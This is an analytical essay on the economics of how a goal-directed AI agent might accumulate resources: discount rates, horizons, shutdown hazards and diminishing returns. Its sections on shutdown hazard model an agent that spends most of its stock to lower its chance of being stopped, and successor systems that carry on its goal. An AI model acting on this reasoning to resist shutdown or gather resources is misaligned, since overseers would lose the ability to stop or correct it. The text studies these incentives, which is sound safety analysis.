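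With a horizon of 100 years, the agent computes no digits for the first ninety. By then its data centres are worth about 810,000 units, and over the last ten years they produce digits worth about the same amount. Had it computed digits from the start and never reinvested, it would have produced 1,000 units' worth. The exact timing of the switch matters much less than having a long period of growth. Switching five years too late reduces the total by 18%, and switching ten years too early reduces it by 26%.

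If an agent with the same goal could also spend its stock, it would grow for longer, reinvesting everything until the last moment and then putting about 2.2 million units into digits at once. An agent whose assets can't be cashed in starts on its goal earlier because it needs time to use them.

Annual colonies of bumblebees and wasps face nearly the same problem. The colony dies at the end of the season, and only its new queens and males carry its genes into the next year. Workers correspond to the data centres because they gather the food that raises more workers or new queens and males, but cannot become queens themselves. In the classical model of such colonies, the best strategy is to raise only workers until about one generation before the end of the season, then only queens and males. Some species show this pattern. In several others, colonies raise workers alongside queens and males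 for a while, which biologists usually explain as a hedge against seasons of uncertain length or food supply.

### Why distant deadlines matter little at first

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described a more general pattern in 1958, now known as the *turnpike theorem*. A driver going a short distance takes the local roads, but on a long journey it is faster to drive to the motorway (a turnpike, in American usage), stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the destination, even if this route is less direct.

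Suppose an economy has several kinds of capital, and its planner wants to end with as much as possible of a particular mix. One mix grows faster than any other. If the horizon is long enough, the best plan moves towards that fastest-growing mix early, stays close to it most of the time, and switches to the desired mix only near the end. For example, one agent might ultimately want computers and another power stations. If growth is fastest with a balance of both, each agent will hold something close to that balance for most of its existence, and an observer may not be able to tell their goals apart until late.

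A similar result holds for saving. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, considers an economy with an endless future and diminishing returns to capital. On the best path, the capital stock approaches the level at which one more unit earns exactly the utility discount rate. If the future is long but finite, the stock moves close to that level, stays near it, and moves away towards the end.

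With constant returns there is no such level, but distant deadlines still matter little. A logarithmic agent with ρ = 2% and an endless future consumes 2% of its stock a year. It consumes 2.04% with 200 years left, 2.3% with 100 and 3.2% with 50. The share exceeds the 10% return only in the last eleven years. A long record of growth is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep growing, and a deadline a century away gives its neighbours very little protection.

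### Goals that pay off once

So far, the agent has gained something in every year it consumed. Other goals depend only on a single final result, such as the number of machines the agent owns on a given day or the quality of a computation it can run only once.

If only the stock at a fixed date counts, the agent should reinvest everything until then, because earlier consumption adds nothing and reinvestment makes the final stock larger. This is true of every goal that rises with the final stock, however slowly. The goal's curvature affects which gambles the agent would accept along the way, but it doesn't affect saving when returns are certain. But if nothing above 1,000 units counts, an agent that starts with 100 units and earns 10% a year, compounded continuously, could reach that level in about 23 years and would then have no reason to prefer further growth to anything else.

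The problem changes if the agent can choose the date. Suppose it will use its whole stock at one moment, gets ln K when it does, and discounts that payoff at ρ. Waiting another year adds r to the logarithm, because the stock grows by the same percentage every year. It also delays the payoff, which costs ρ times ln K. The agent stops when the two are equal:

ln K = r/ρ.

With r = 10% and ρ = 1%, the agent stops when ln K is 10. Starting from a single unit, it takes 100 years to get there and then holds about 22,000 units. The discounted payoff is 3.7. Stopping after 50 years would have given 3.0, and stopping after 200 years would have given 2.7.

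Here diminishing returns end the growth, which they did not do in the previous section. An agent with one payoff has to postpone all of it, whereas an agent that consumes every year can postpone part of its consumption and enjoy the rest. The gain from waiting stays at 0.10 a year, while the loss from waiting rises with the size of the payoff.

The result is fragile because it depends on the stock size at which the payoff is zero. Suppose the payoff is ln K + 5 instead of ln K. Each doubling of the stock still adds the same amount to the payoff, but the agent now stops when ln K is 5, after 50 years and with only 148 units. If the payoff is ln K − 5, it waits 150 years and accumulates 3.3 million units. Adding a constant makes no difference to an agent that consumes every year until a fixed date, since every plan gains the same amount. With a single payoff, the agent receives the constant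 only when it stops, so a larger constant is a reason to stop sooner. Measuring the stock in cents instead of dollars has the same effect unless the designer corrects for it, because the change adds 4.6 to the stock's logarithm.

Koopmans found the same sensitivity in a model of a society that lives off an exhaustible resource. Higher consumption uses up the resource sooner, so choosing how much to consume also determines how long the society lasts. The best path then depends on which level of consumption counts as zero utility.

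Without diminishing returns, an agent whose return r exceeds its discount rate ρ never stops if its payoff is proportional to its stock, because the payoff's discounted value grows at r − ρ a year. A payoff proportional to the square root of the stock grows at half of r, or 5%, so an agent with ρ = 1% never stops in that case either. But if the payoff is 1 − 1/K, which can never exceed 1, the same agent, starting with one unit, stops after only 24 years, with 11 units. In general, the agent stops when the percentage growth of its payoff has fallen to ρ. A ceiling on value therefore limits how long an agent with a single payoff accumulates, although it did little to restrain agents that consume every year.

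### Does patience always delay stopping?

Under the rule ln K = r/ρ, a lower discount rate means a later stop and a larger stock. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) show that the later stop holds more generally. Their agent runs a project that brings gains or losses while it lasts and pays a termination value when the agent ends it. They prove that a more patient agent never stops earlier, even when the payoffs are random, provided that termination values are never negative and the agent can stop at any time. A patient agent may accept losses now for later gains when an impatient one would quit.

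The result can fail if ending the project is costly. Suppose an agent must clean up pollution when it stops, at a cost that rises by 5% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, the agent should postpone the cleanup as long as it can, but with a rate of 2% it should do it now. The result can also fail if the agent cannot stop when it wants to. Suppose a project brings a gain in the first year and a large loss in the second, and an agent that accepts it must stay for both years. An impatient agent may accept it for the early gain when a patient one would refuse.

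Patience can also make an agent stop sooner when it controls its own pace. In an example by Quah and Strulovici, the agent must pass through a preliminary stage to reach a very profitable one, and quits when the profitable stage ends. Going through the first stage slowly brings a small income, while hurrying costs a little. The patient agent hurries, so it reaches and finishes the profitable stage sooner.

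This reversal can't occur if payoffs depend only on one quantity, such as the agent's stock, and always rise with it, and if stopping itself brings no payoff. A more patient agent then keeps its stock at least as high at every moment as a less patient one would, and stops no earlier. Quah and Strulovici apply the same method to saving and find that a more patient agent holds at least as much capital at all times, whatever the shape of its goal and even if returns increase with scale. So patience has a fairly general link to the size of the stock, but a weaker one to how long a project lasts. Making an agent impatient so that it finishes its task early could therefore have the opposite effect.

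### No end date and no impatience

If an agent has neither a deadline nor any impatience, there may be no best plan. In the simplest case, the agent receives a single payoff of ln K and ρ = 0. Each extra year of waiting adds 0.10 to the payoff, and no discounting offsets the gain, so a later date is always better. But an agent that always waits collects nothing, which is worse than stopping at any date when it holds more than one unit.

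The logarithmic agent that consumes every year has the same difficulty. With a horizon of T years, it starts by consuming a share 1/T of its stock. If it has 100 units, it consumes 1 unit in the first year for a horizon of a century, 0.1 for a thousand years, and 0.0001 for a million. As the horizon lengthens, the plan approaches consuming nothing, which is the worst possible plan. The Ramsey rule doesn't solve this. With ρ = 0, it requires consumption to grow at 10% a year, so the agent would have to set aside an equal share of its present stock for each of infinitely many years. Any share above zero would add up to more than the whole stock.

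If the agent consumes 2% of its stock each year, its consumption starts at 2 units and grows at 8%. If it consumes 1% instead, its consumption starts at 1 unit and grows at 9%. The second plan gives more each year after 69 years, and its total value is higher from year 139 onwards. Consuming 0.5% overtakes the second plan after 277 years, and halving whatever share the agent picks would always be better in the long run.

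The economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that someone with no time preference who could earn interest would postpone consumption forever. Pavel Potužák re-examines this claim using the standard condition for optimal saving. Under that condition, as the horizon becomes endless, the value of an extra unit of consumption in the distant future must shrink toward zero relative to its value today. This can happen because the agent consumes nothing today, as Mises claimed, or because it eventually becomes so rich that an extra unit is worth nothing. An agent with logarithmic utility doesn't have enough resources for the second path, but agents whose utility has greater curvature do.

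### Bliss and the overtaking criterion

Ramsey considered discounting "ethically indefensible" and needed a way to compare plans without it. Total enjoyment over an endless future is usually infinite, so he could not look for the plan with the largest total. Instead he added up each year's shortfall from Bliss, the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall. This shortfall is finite if a community reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough. Any plan that stays a fixed distance below Bliss has an infinite shortfall and is infinitely worse than one whose shortfall is finite.

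The amount saved per year, times the value of an extra unit of consumption, should therefore equal the current shortfall from Bliss. Keynes argued that if a community saving z pounds a year spends one pound more than planned, it delays its whole approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. It then endures the current shortfall for that much longer, and on the best plan the resulting loss equals the value of consuming the extra pound.

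For an agent whose value is −1/c (θ = 2), Bliss is zero. The shortfall from Bliss is 1/c and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², so the agent should save as much as it consumes. With 100 units earning 10% a year and no discounting, it consumes 5 units a year, reinvests 5 and grows at 5%. More generally, Ramsey found that an agent whose goal has constant curvature θ above 1 should save a share 1/θ of its income. That share is 91% at θ = 1.1 and reaches 100% at θ = 1, the logarithmic case, which is the borderline where the best plan turns into endless postponement.

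Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a finite maximum, which excluded goals like the logarithmic one. This assumption is plausible for people, but it is not clear why it should hold for an agent that counts digits of pi. Physical limits on the agent's resources may, however, impose a different kind of ceiling.

Later economists replaced Ramsey's method with the *overtaking criterion*, which does not require Bliss. *The Ramsey model* defines a plan as optimal if, for every feasible alternative, there is a date after which the plan's cumulative value is always at least as large as the alternative's. Both totals may grow without limit, since only the difference between them matters. In Ramsey's problem with diminishing returns to capital, the criterion selects a path towards the "golden rule" stock, the capital stock that supports the highest sustainable consumption. This path violates the transversality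 condition that rules out waste in discounted problems, because the agent keeps a valuable stock forever. The agent needs that stock to sustain its consumption, so keeping it is not wasteful.

The criterion doesn't always identify a best plan, and in the logarithmic case with constant returns, every plan is worse than some other. Cai and Nitta prove that under two fairly general conditions, the best endless plan is the limit of the optimal plans for longer and longer finite horizons. For the logarithmic agent that limit is to consume nothing, so the method fails. Even with diminishing returns to capital, a best plan may not exist. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, construct a growth model with two state variables and a unique golden rule in which no overtaking-optimal plan exists from any starting point close to the golden rule.

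Koopmans objected to settling the discount rate on ethical grounds before knowing what it would imply. His 1965 study had found that some goals that look reasonable in advance allow no optimal path, even when technology never changes. Ramsey's refusal to discount works if the population is constant, or if it grows but the planner counts only the average person's welfare in each generation. But if each person counts equally and the population grows forever, there is no best plan, because delaying the reward for earlier sacrifices a little longer always improves the plan. With a population growing at 3% a year, the planner must discount at 3% or more for a best plan to exist. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future puts mathematical limits on ethics that welfare economists had not met in problems with a finite number of people.

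A finite horizon solves the problem only formally. Koopmans wrote in 1975 that if the planner keeps ρ at zero and ignores everything after a century, the result is an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up" of consumption near the end. The 100-year agent at the start of this section behaves this way, but that is not irrational if its task really ends after a century. The objection applies to a planner who cares about what comes later and picks an end date only to make the calculation work.

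### What an agent might do when no plan is best

An agent that has to act will do something even if its goal does not single out a best plan. Its behavior in that case depends on how it makes decisions, so two agents with the same goal may behave very differently.

An agent with a single payoff that each year compares acting now with acting next year will always wait. An agent that accepts any result above a threshold will eventually act. If the threshold is ln K = 20, an agent that starts with 100 units will act after 154 years, with about 485 million units. The threshold is arbitrary, since a higher one would have been better, but the agent does get a payoff.

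An agent can also plan for a fixed number of years ahead and keep moving the end date forward. A logarithmic agent that continuously revises its plan as though it always had 100 years left consumes a hundredth of its stock each year, like an agent with an endless future and a discount rate of 1%. Its stock grows at 9% forever, because it never reaches the final decade of its plan, when it would spend down its stock. With a moving horizon of eight years, its stock would shrink by 2.5% a year. If the agent valued only the stock left at the end of the planning period, it would reinvest everything forever, however short the period.

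If the agent has even a small discount rate, for instance because it allows for a chance of being shut down, a best plan exists again. At ρ = 0.0001%, an agent that has 100 units and consumes every year starts by consuming a ten-thousandth of a unit a year, but its consumption passes one unit a year after 92 years. An agent with the same discount rate and a single payoff of ln K would wait about a million years to collect it.

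## What sets an agent's discount rate

The discount rate ρ has so far been a given number, but an agent can have several reasons for caring less about later results. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time preference" to mean preferring value now to the same value later. The broader term "time discounting" covers every reason for giving a later outcome less weight, including the chance that it never comes. Paul Samuelson combined all these reasons into a single rate when he introduced the standard model in 1937.

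In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae distinguished impatience from danger as reasons for saving little. He observed that people save more in healthy countries and safe occupations, whereas "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals". A soldier who spends his pay need not be impatient, since he may doubt that he will live to spend it later. An artificial agent may also save little because of pure impatience or because it is in danger. Making it safer will lead it to save more only if danger is the cause, and in that case the agent also has a reason to reduce the danger itself.

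### The chance of being stopped

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) added the risk of death to the theory of saving by weighting the value of consumption at each age by the chance of still being alive. In the simplest case, the hazard rate λ is constant, so someone who has lived a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than someone born yesterday (Econ-ARK, *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*).

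At a constant hazard, the agent's chance of lasting t years is e^(−λt). It gets the value of its consumption at time t only if it lasts that long, so its expected total is

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) e^(−λt) ln c(t) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ+λ)t) ln c(t) dt.

This is the original problem with ρ + λ in place of ρ. The logarithmic agent therefore consumes a share ρ + λ of its stock each year, and while it survives, its stock grows at r − ρ − λ. With a return of 20% and ρ = 1%, the results are:

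| Hazard rate λ | Average time until shutdown | Share of stock consumed per year | Change in stock per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no shutdown | 1% | grows 19%, doubling every 3.6 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 6% | grows 14%, doubling every 5 years |
| 19% | 5.3 years | 20% | none |
| 25% | 4 years | 26% | shrinks 6%, halving every 11.6 years |

A hazard affects growth differently from a deadline. At this return, a perfectly patient agent that knows it has exactly twenty years would grow for fifteen of them and then run its stock down to nothing. An agent with a 5% hazard also has twenty years on average, but however long it has survived, it can expect twenty more, so it never reaches a final phase of spending and keeps growing until something stops it. It has an even chance of lasting at least 14 years, by which time it holds about seven times its starting stock.

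A risk of shutdown also affects an agent differently from a loss of resources. Suppose thieves take 5% of the stock every year but leave the agent running. Its return falls from 20% to 15%, and it still consumes only 1% of its stock, so it grows at 14%. With a 5% hazard of shutdown instead, the return stays at 20% but the agent consumes 6% of its stock a year. It again grows at 14%, so an observer who saw only the growth rate could not tell which danger the agent faced.

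An agent can partly insure against shutdown. Yaari considered consumers who can buy annuities, which pay a higher return in exchange for whatever the buyer leaves at death. At a fair price, the extra return equals the hazard rate. The agent facing λ = 25% would then earn 45% a year, consume 26% and grow at 19%, the same growth rate as if it faced no hazard. In effect, it sells the stock it would otherwise leave unused. This requires an insurer willing to deal with the agent and able to collect.

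### When the goal outlives the agent

Suppose an AI system expects its developer to replace it within about a year, so that λ is 100%. If it values only its own reward, or digits of pi that it computes itself, it will grow its resources only if they return at least 101% a year. But if it wants digits computed by anyone, replacement may not matter, because a successor with the same goal that takes over the data centres will use the saved resources to compute more digits. The relevant hazard is then the chance that resources stop serving the goal, whether or not the original system is still running.

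If p is the chance that an agent's resources will still serve its goal after a shutdown, the effective hazard is (1 − p)λ. At λ = 25% and p = 0, the agent runs down its stock of resources. If there is an 80% chance that the next system will continue its work, the effective hazard falls to 5%, and the agent plans for growth of 14% a year. Frequent replacement therefore restrains an agent only if its successors have different goals, or if it doesn't care what happens after it is shut down.

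*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a similar distinction for people. In its model, each person faces a yearly chance of dying and humanity faces a separate yearly chance of extinction. A selfish person discounts for both, since either one ends their consumption. Someone who values the consumption of all their descendants as much as their own can hedge against their own death by having children. If births exactly replace deaths, only the risk of extinction remains in their discount rate.

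Suppose the yearly risk is 2% for individual death and 0.1% for extinction. The selfish person then discounts at about 2.1% a year, while the head of a family line of constant size discounts at 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner also apply the calculation to a gene, for which births offset less of the risk of individual death because a child carries only about half of each parent's genome. If births count half as much as deaths, the gene's discount rate is about 1.1%. Every rate includes the full extinction risk, because extinction would remove the descendants too.

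They add that the discount rate depends on the risk people believe they face, which is highly speculative for an event that has never happened. A known extinction date would act as a horizon and add nothing to the discount rate before then.

### Spending to lower the hazard

This leads to the paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title: if people come to believe that extinction is likelier, they become less patient, and so less willing to make sacrifices now for safety later. They see only one exception, which is a measure that people believe would lower the risk. Their model contains no such measure, so it can't show how large the exception is.

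Suppose the logarithmic agent has 100 units, a 20% return and ρ = 1%, and can make a single payment to lower its hazard permanently. At a hazard of 5%, it would pay up to 69 units to lower it by one percentage point. At 25%, it would pay only about 10 units for the same reduction, because the remaining 24% hazard would probably end it soon anyway. So the paradox holds for small reductions. But to go from 25% to 5%, the agent would pay up to 97 units. The roughly 3 units it had left would grow at 14% a year, and it would expect to survive long enough to benefit.

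Protection can also be worthwhile when it uses up resources every year. If keeping the hazard at 5% uses up a tenth of the stock each year, the agent's return falls to 10%, but its stock still grows at 4% a year instead of shrinking, as it would without protection. A designer can keep an AI system from accumulating resources by making shutdown likely only as long as the system can't do anything about the threat, and the threat gives a capable system a strong reason to try.

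These calculations depend on the value the agent places on shutdown. They give shutdown a utility of zero, the same as running on 1 unit a year, because ln 1 is zero. If the agent's goal made shutdown as good as running on 100 units a year, the agent would prefer the 25% hazard to the 5% one even if lowering the hazard took no resources. The value placed on shutdown has no effect on saving when the hazard is fixed, but it determines whether the agent resists shutdown.

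### Would a fast thinker stay at home?

In September 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, argued over whether superintelligences would discount the future so heavily that they never left their own star system. The background was the Fermi paradox, which is that we see no sign of extraterrestrials even though the universe seems to have so much room for them. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson had asked which step between dead matter and a visibly expanding civilisation is so hard that almost nothing completes it.

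Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, described a superintelligence that uses up everything in its own system but goes no further. He imagined it trying to maximise its computing speed and capacity until some breakthrough made it stop wanting more. Any mass it sent to another star could instead add to its local computing capacity at once, while the benefit of the voyage would come only after a vast number of computational cycles. Clemmensen thought it might even turn itself into a neutron star to shorten the distance its internal signals had to travel.

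Hanson (1996) argued that discount rates are "evolutionarily endogenous", meaning that competition shapes them. If a system's components have different discount rates, those whose rates best match the feasible growth rate come to dominate. Once local resources run out and growth stops, components with lower discount rates take over, until expanding to other stars becomes attractive.

This assumes competitors, but Clemmensen assumed a single superintelligence in each star system. Each might conclude that star travel isn't worthwhile. Hanson replied that whether something is worthwhile depends on the preferences of whoever decides, and that even one mind may act like a weighted average of many preferences. Clemmensen needed a process that would make every such mind give almost no weight to distant returns. Evolutionary selection can make preferences converge, but it seemed to favour preferences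 that give distant returns substantial weight. Hanson added that without some pressure to conform, one should expect motives to vary across the visible universe.

Clemmensen thought a superintelligence's speed of thought would set its discount rate, because on its own time scale any return from outside the system would come too late to be useful. Hanson saw no reason why computer hardware should determine a natural discount rate. Clemmensen, who said he was no economist, then restated his argument in terms of the probe's mass. He said a probe could bring back only mass or information, and he assumed that the same mass, kept at home, could compute the information long before the probe returned. Hanson objected that some things cannot be computed without the right inputs. He wrote that a proof that computers have some universal minimum discount rate would be well worth publishing, but that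 Clemmensen was a long way from one.

Bostrom then joined in, signing himself Nicholas. The archive dates his message to January 1980, but Clemmensen quoted it on 25 September 1996. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might discount heavily because it shared the human bias towards the near future, or because a space mission would take capital away from valuable computation now. For the second reason to keep it at home, returns to capital would have to flatten so sharply that a slight loss of capital greatly reduced its useful computing while a slight gain added next to nothing. A threshold at one particular size would not be enough. Superintelligences would start with different amounts of capital, and each new star system would add a large amount at once, so most would overshoot the threshold and have capital to spare for further missions. The investment would be tiny compared with the total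 stock, while the gains might arrive after a thousand years and last for billions.

Clemmensen replied that he did not really believe superintelligences would act this way. He thought their motives were incomprehensible to people, and had meant the "computational discount rate" only as an example of something common to all superintelligences that might stop them from exploring. On 27 September Hanson answered that even if only one star system in ten cared about seeing the distant universe up close, a filter of ten to the twenty would still need explaining. He also repeated that competition shapes discount rates, and mentioned academic papers on the subject. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) cites two such works, which argue that evolution favours people whose discounting reflects the growth rate.

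At the end of the thread, another subscriber replaced "superintelligence" with "corporation" throughout Bostrom's message. Clemmensen concluded that a profit-making corporation running at such speeds would not colonise space either, though a family or a religious group might want to.

### Subjective and calendar time

A calculation supports Bostrom's point. Suppose a superintelligence has turned a star system with the mass of the Sun into computers, and can send out a thousand-tonne probe that will do the same to a similar system in a thousand years. Building the probe uses about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of the first system's mass. Under logarithmic returns, the agent loses about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ units of value every year, and gains 0.69 units, the natural logarithm of 2, every year from the thousandth year onwards. The mission is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 5.6% a year.

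The curvature, θ, hardly matters here. With θ = 2, the limit is 5.5%. An agent with a discount rate of 1% would stay at home only if θ were about 10²⁰, which is the extremely sharp flattening that Bostrom described.

Clemmensen's argument about the probe's mass also fails. Faster thinking makes that mass more useful at home, but it makes the new system more useful by the same factor. Once at work, the new system would need less than a trillionth of a second to make up for the computing that mass could have done at home in a thousand years.

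The discount rate, however, could determine whether an agent accepts a mission to a star that takes a thousand years to pay off. Consider a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person and discounts at 1% per *subjective* year, the amount of thinking a person does in a year. A calendar year contains a million such years, so the weight this mind gives to the future halves every 36 minutes. To such a mind, no star could be worth a thousand-year wait. Even a mind only six times faster than a person would refuse the mission with the same discount rate per subjective year.

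But this argument proves too much, because such an agent would also refuse any local investment that didn't double its resources in less than 36 minutes. Even light takes longer than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. The agent would hardly build a data centre, let alone use up the whole star system, as Clemmensen's superintelligence does before it stops.

Which clock applies depends on why the agent discounts:

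- The chance that a war or an asteroid destroys it depends on calendar time, and thinking faster doesn't change it.
- The chance that an internal error corrupts its goal may rise with every computation, in which case a faster mind does face a higher hazard per year.
- Pure impatience follows whichever clock the goal specifies. An agent that discounts per step of computation becomes less patient in calendar time when it gets faster hardware, whereas one that discounts per year does not.

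Clemmensen's original scenario makes more sense as a short-horizon case. His superintelligence wants computing power only until it achieves a breakthrough. If that takes ten years with the mass of one star system, resources that arrive in a thousand years are useless, even to a perfectly patient agent. Faster thinking would bring the breakthrough sooner and shorten the horizon further.

### Changing one's mind

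With a constant discount rate, the weight an agent gives to year 11 relative to year 10 is the same today as it will be in year 10, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to revise its plan. Ramsey knew this, and *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Barro, 1999) quotes his example of a rate that is higher for the first fifty years. People in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one.

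Experiments on animals and people suggest that their discount rates do fall with delay. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes this with a *hyperbolic* discount function, which gives a result t years away the weight

(1 + at)^(−b/a).

The discount rate is then b/(1 + at), which starts at b and falls towards zero. Laibson also uses a simpler *quasi-hyperbolic* version, which multiplies the value of every later period by β once and by a constant δ for each period of delay.

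For example, an agent with β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 and yearly periods might be able to save one unit in year 5 to get 1.1 units in year 6, amounts small enough that diminishing returns don't matter. Today, the agent discounts both years by β, so saving looks 9% better than spending and the agent plans to save. In year 5, β applies only to year 6, so the 1.1 units are worth 0.65 and the agent spends the one unit instead. The agent may plan every year to save and never do so. Laibson gives the example of someone who wants to start an aggressive savings plan next year, but when next year comes wants to postpone it again.

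An agent that foresees this may try to limit its own later choices. Laibson models an asset whose owner must decide to sell it one period before receiving the money, and so can't act on a sudden wish to spend it. He counts pensions, houses and shares in a personal business as such assets, and reports that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households in 1994 was illiquid. He compares them to the goose that laid golden eggs, which benefits its owner greatly over the years but can't be cashed in immediately without a large loss.

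### One over the area under the curve

If the agent can't bind itself, it has to choose today's consumption knowing that its later selves will make their own choices. For logarithmic returns, Barro finds a simple solution. Let D(t) be the weight the agent gives to value t years away, and let

Ω = ∫₀^∞ D(t) dt

be the total area under this discount function. The agent consumes a constant share 1/Ω of its stock each year.

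To see why, suppose the agent consumes a small extra amount x now, which gains it x/c in value. Its stock then shrinks by the fraction x/K. Its later selves consume a fixed share of their stock, so consumption falls by the same fraction at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, this means a loss of x/K in value at each of those dates. Weighting these losses by D(t) and adding them up gives Ωx/K. The gain and the loss balance when c = K/Ω.

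If the discount rate ρ is constant, D(t) = e^(−ρt) and the area under it is 1/ρ, so the agent consumes ρK, as before. Adding a constant hazard rate λ reduces the area to 1/(ρ + λ), so the agent consumes (ρ + λ)K.

When the discount rate falls with delay, the share of wealth an agent consumes each year lies between the short-run and long-run rates. In one of Barro's examples, the discount rate starts at 52% a year and drops towards 2% within a few years. The area under the discount function is 19.3, so the agent consumes 1/19.3, or about 5.2%, of its wealth each year. Short-run impatience therefore matters much less than the initial 52% might suggest. With a 10% return, the agent's wealth grows at 4.8% a year.

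The same agent would grow faster if it could commit to a plan. It would still consume 5.2% at the start, but would then hold its later selves to the long-run rate of 2%, so its growth would rise towards 8%. Starting with 100 units, it would hold about 5,200 after fifty years, compared with 1,100 without commitment. An agent that can lock up its resources or rewrite its own decision procedure may therefore grow much faster than one would expect from its everyday impatience.

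An agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal whether its preferences are consistent or keep changing. Barro notes that the agent without commitment acts exactly like one with a constant discount rate of 1/Ω. According to *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, this holds more widely, because at a constant interest rate either kind of preferences can lead an agent to spend a fixed share of its wealth.

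### When the area is infinite

Some hyperbolic discount functions fall so slowly that the area beneath them is infinite. This happens whenever b/a is 1 or less, as in the curve Laibson uses as an illustration, where b/a is 0.05. If a period is a year, a result one year away counts 56% as much as an immediate one, which looks very impatient, but a result a century away still counts 45% as much.

With a horizon of 100 years, an agent with this discount function starts by consuming 2.1% of its stock a year. With a horizon of 1,000 years it starts at 0.24%, and the share shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens. With an endless future, Barro's formula gives a share of zero, so the agent has no best plan, just like an agent with no impatience, even though it discounts the coming year by 44%. Adding a constant hazard of 1% a year gives the agent a best plan again. The area under the discount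 function is then about 46, and the agent consumes 2.2% a year.

An agent's discount rate can also fall with delay without the agent ever revising its plan. Suppose the agent with a 20% return and ρ = 1% doesn't know how safe it is. Its hazard is either 25% or 1% a year, with equal probability, so its initial estimate is the average, 13%. If it survives for ten years, it can be fairly confident that the lower figure is right, and its estimate falls to about 3%. Its discount rate falls too, but it keeps the same plan because it expected this from the start.

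The area under the agent's discount function is the average of the areas for the two hazards, or about 27, so it begins by consuming 3.7% of its stock and growing at 16.3% a year. If it knew its hazard was 13%, it would consume 14% and grow at 6%. Uncertainty makes the agent save more because savings are useful mainly if it survives for a long time, which is most likely if the hazard is low. An AI system that thinks there is an even chance of early shutdown may therefore accumulate resources almost as fast as one that expects to be left running.

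## How productive reinvestment is, and what limits it

An agent that earns 10% a year on its first data centre is unlikely to earn 10% on its billionth. It uses the best sites and the cheapest electricity first, and it may run out of people to maintain the machines. Economists call the extra yearly output from one more unit of resources the *marginal product*. The return r is the marginal product minus *depreciation*, δ, the share of the stock that wears out each year. If the marginal product falls as the stock grows, r falls too, and reinvestment may stop being worthwhile even though the agent could still use more resources.

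### Where growth stops

The Ramsey rule holds at every moment with whatever return the agent then earns. Consumption therefore rises as long as r exceeds ρ, and growth stops when

marginal product = ρ + δ.

This condition is known as the *modified golden rule*. With ρ = 0 it gives the golden rule stock.

Suppose output is proportional to the stock raised to the power 1/3, so that doubling the stock cuts the marginal product by 37%. Each year, a fraction δ = 5% of the stock wears out. The agent starts with 100 units, where the marginal product is 15%, so its return after wear is 10%.

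| Utility discount rate ρ | Marginal product at which growth stops | Final stock | Final consumption per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 215 | 47.3 |
| 2% | 7% | 314 | 50.2 |
| 1% | 6% | 395 | 51.4 |
| 0 | 5% | 520 | 52.0 |

With ρ = 2%, this agent stops growing at about 314 units. An agent with the same discount rate and a constant 10% return would have about 298,000 units after a century and still be growing.

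Patience now affects the final size of the stock instead of the long-run growth rate, which is zero for every agent in the table. The effect is modest. The final stock is proportional to (ρ + δ)^(−1/(1−α)), where the exponent α is 1/3. Cutting ρ from 4% to 1% lowers ρ + δ from 9% to 6%, which raises the final stock by a factor of 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84. Consumption rises by less than 9%, because the agent needs most of the extra output to replace worn-out machines.

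Curvature doesn't appear in the condition, so an agent with logarithmic returns and one with θ = 4 stop growing at the same size. They differ only in how quickly they reach it. With ρ = 1%, the logarithmic agent halves the remaining gap about every 10 years as it nears that size, and the other does so about every 22 years.

The exponent matters much more. With an exponent of 1/2, the same cut in ρ multiplies the final stock by 2.25. With 0.9 it multiplies the stock by 58, and with 0.99 by about 4 × 10¹⁷. At an exponent of 1, returns no longer diminish and the stock has no final size, as in the AK model. A small error in estimating how fast returns diminish could therefore change the predicted final stock far more than a large error in estimating the agent's patience.

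Better technology also raises the level at which the agent's stock stops growing. Doubling the output from any given stock multiplies the final stock by 2.8, a larger increase than the cut in ρ produces. If technology improves by 2% a year forever, the agent's stock and consumption eventually grow at 3% a year, whatever its discount rate.

### When growth need not stop

For growth to continue forever without new technology, the marginal product must stay above ρ + δ by some margin, however large the stock becomes. It may fall at first. Suppose it starts at 15% and settles at 8%, so that the return after 5% depreciation never drops below 3%. The discount rate then determines whether growth ends. An agent with logarithmic utility and ρ = 2% ends up growing at 1% a year forever, whereas one with ρ = 4% eventually stops growing.

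In human economies, the marginal product of capital has mostly fallen as capital has accumulated, because machines need people. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, each unit earns less and each hour of labour earns more. They cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the US economy does not easily replace labour.

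They also argue from history that machines cannot yet multiply without additional workers. If machines could, every advance in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, because the machines would reproduce faster. But the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

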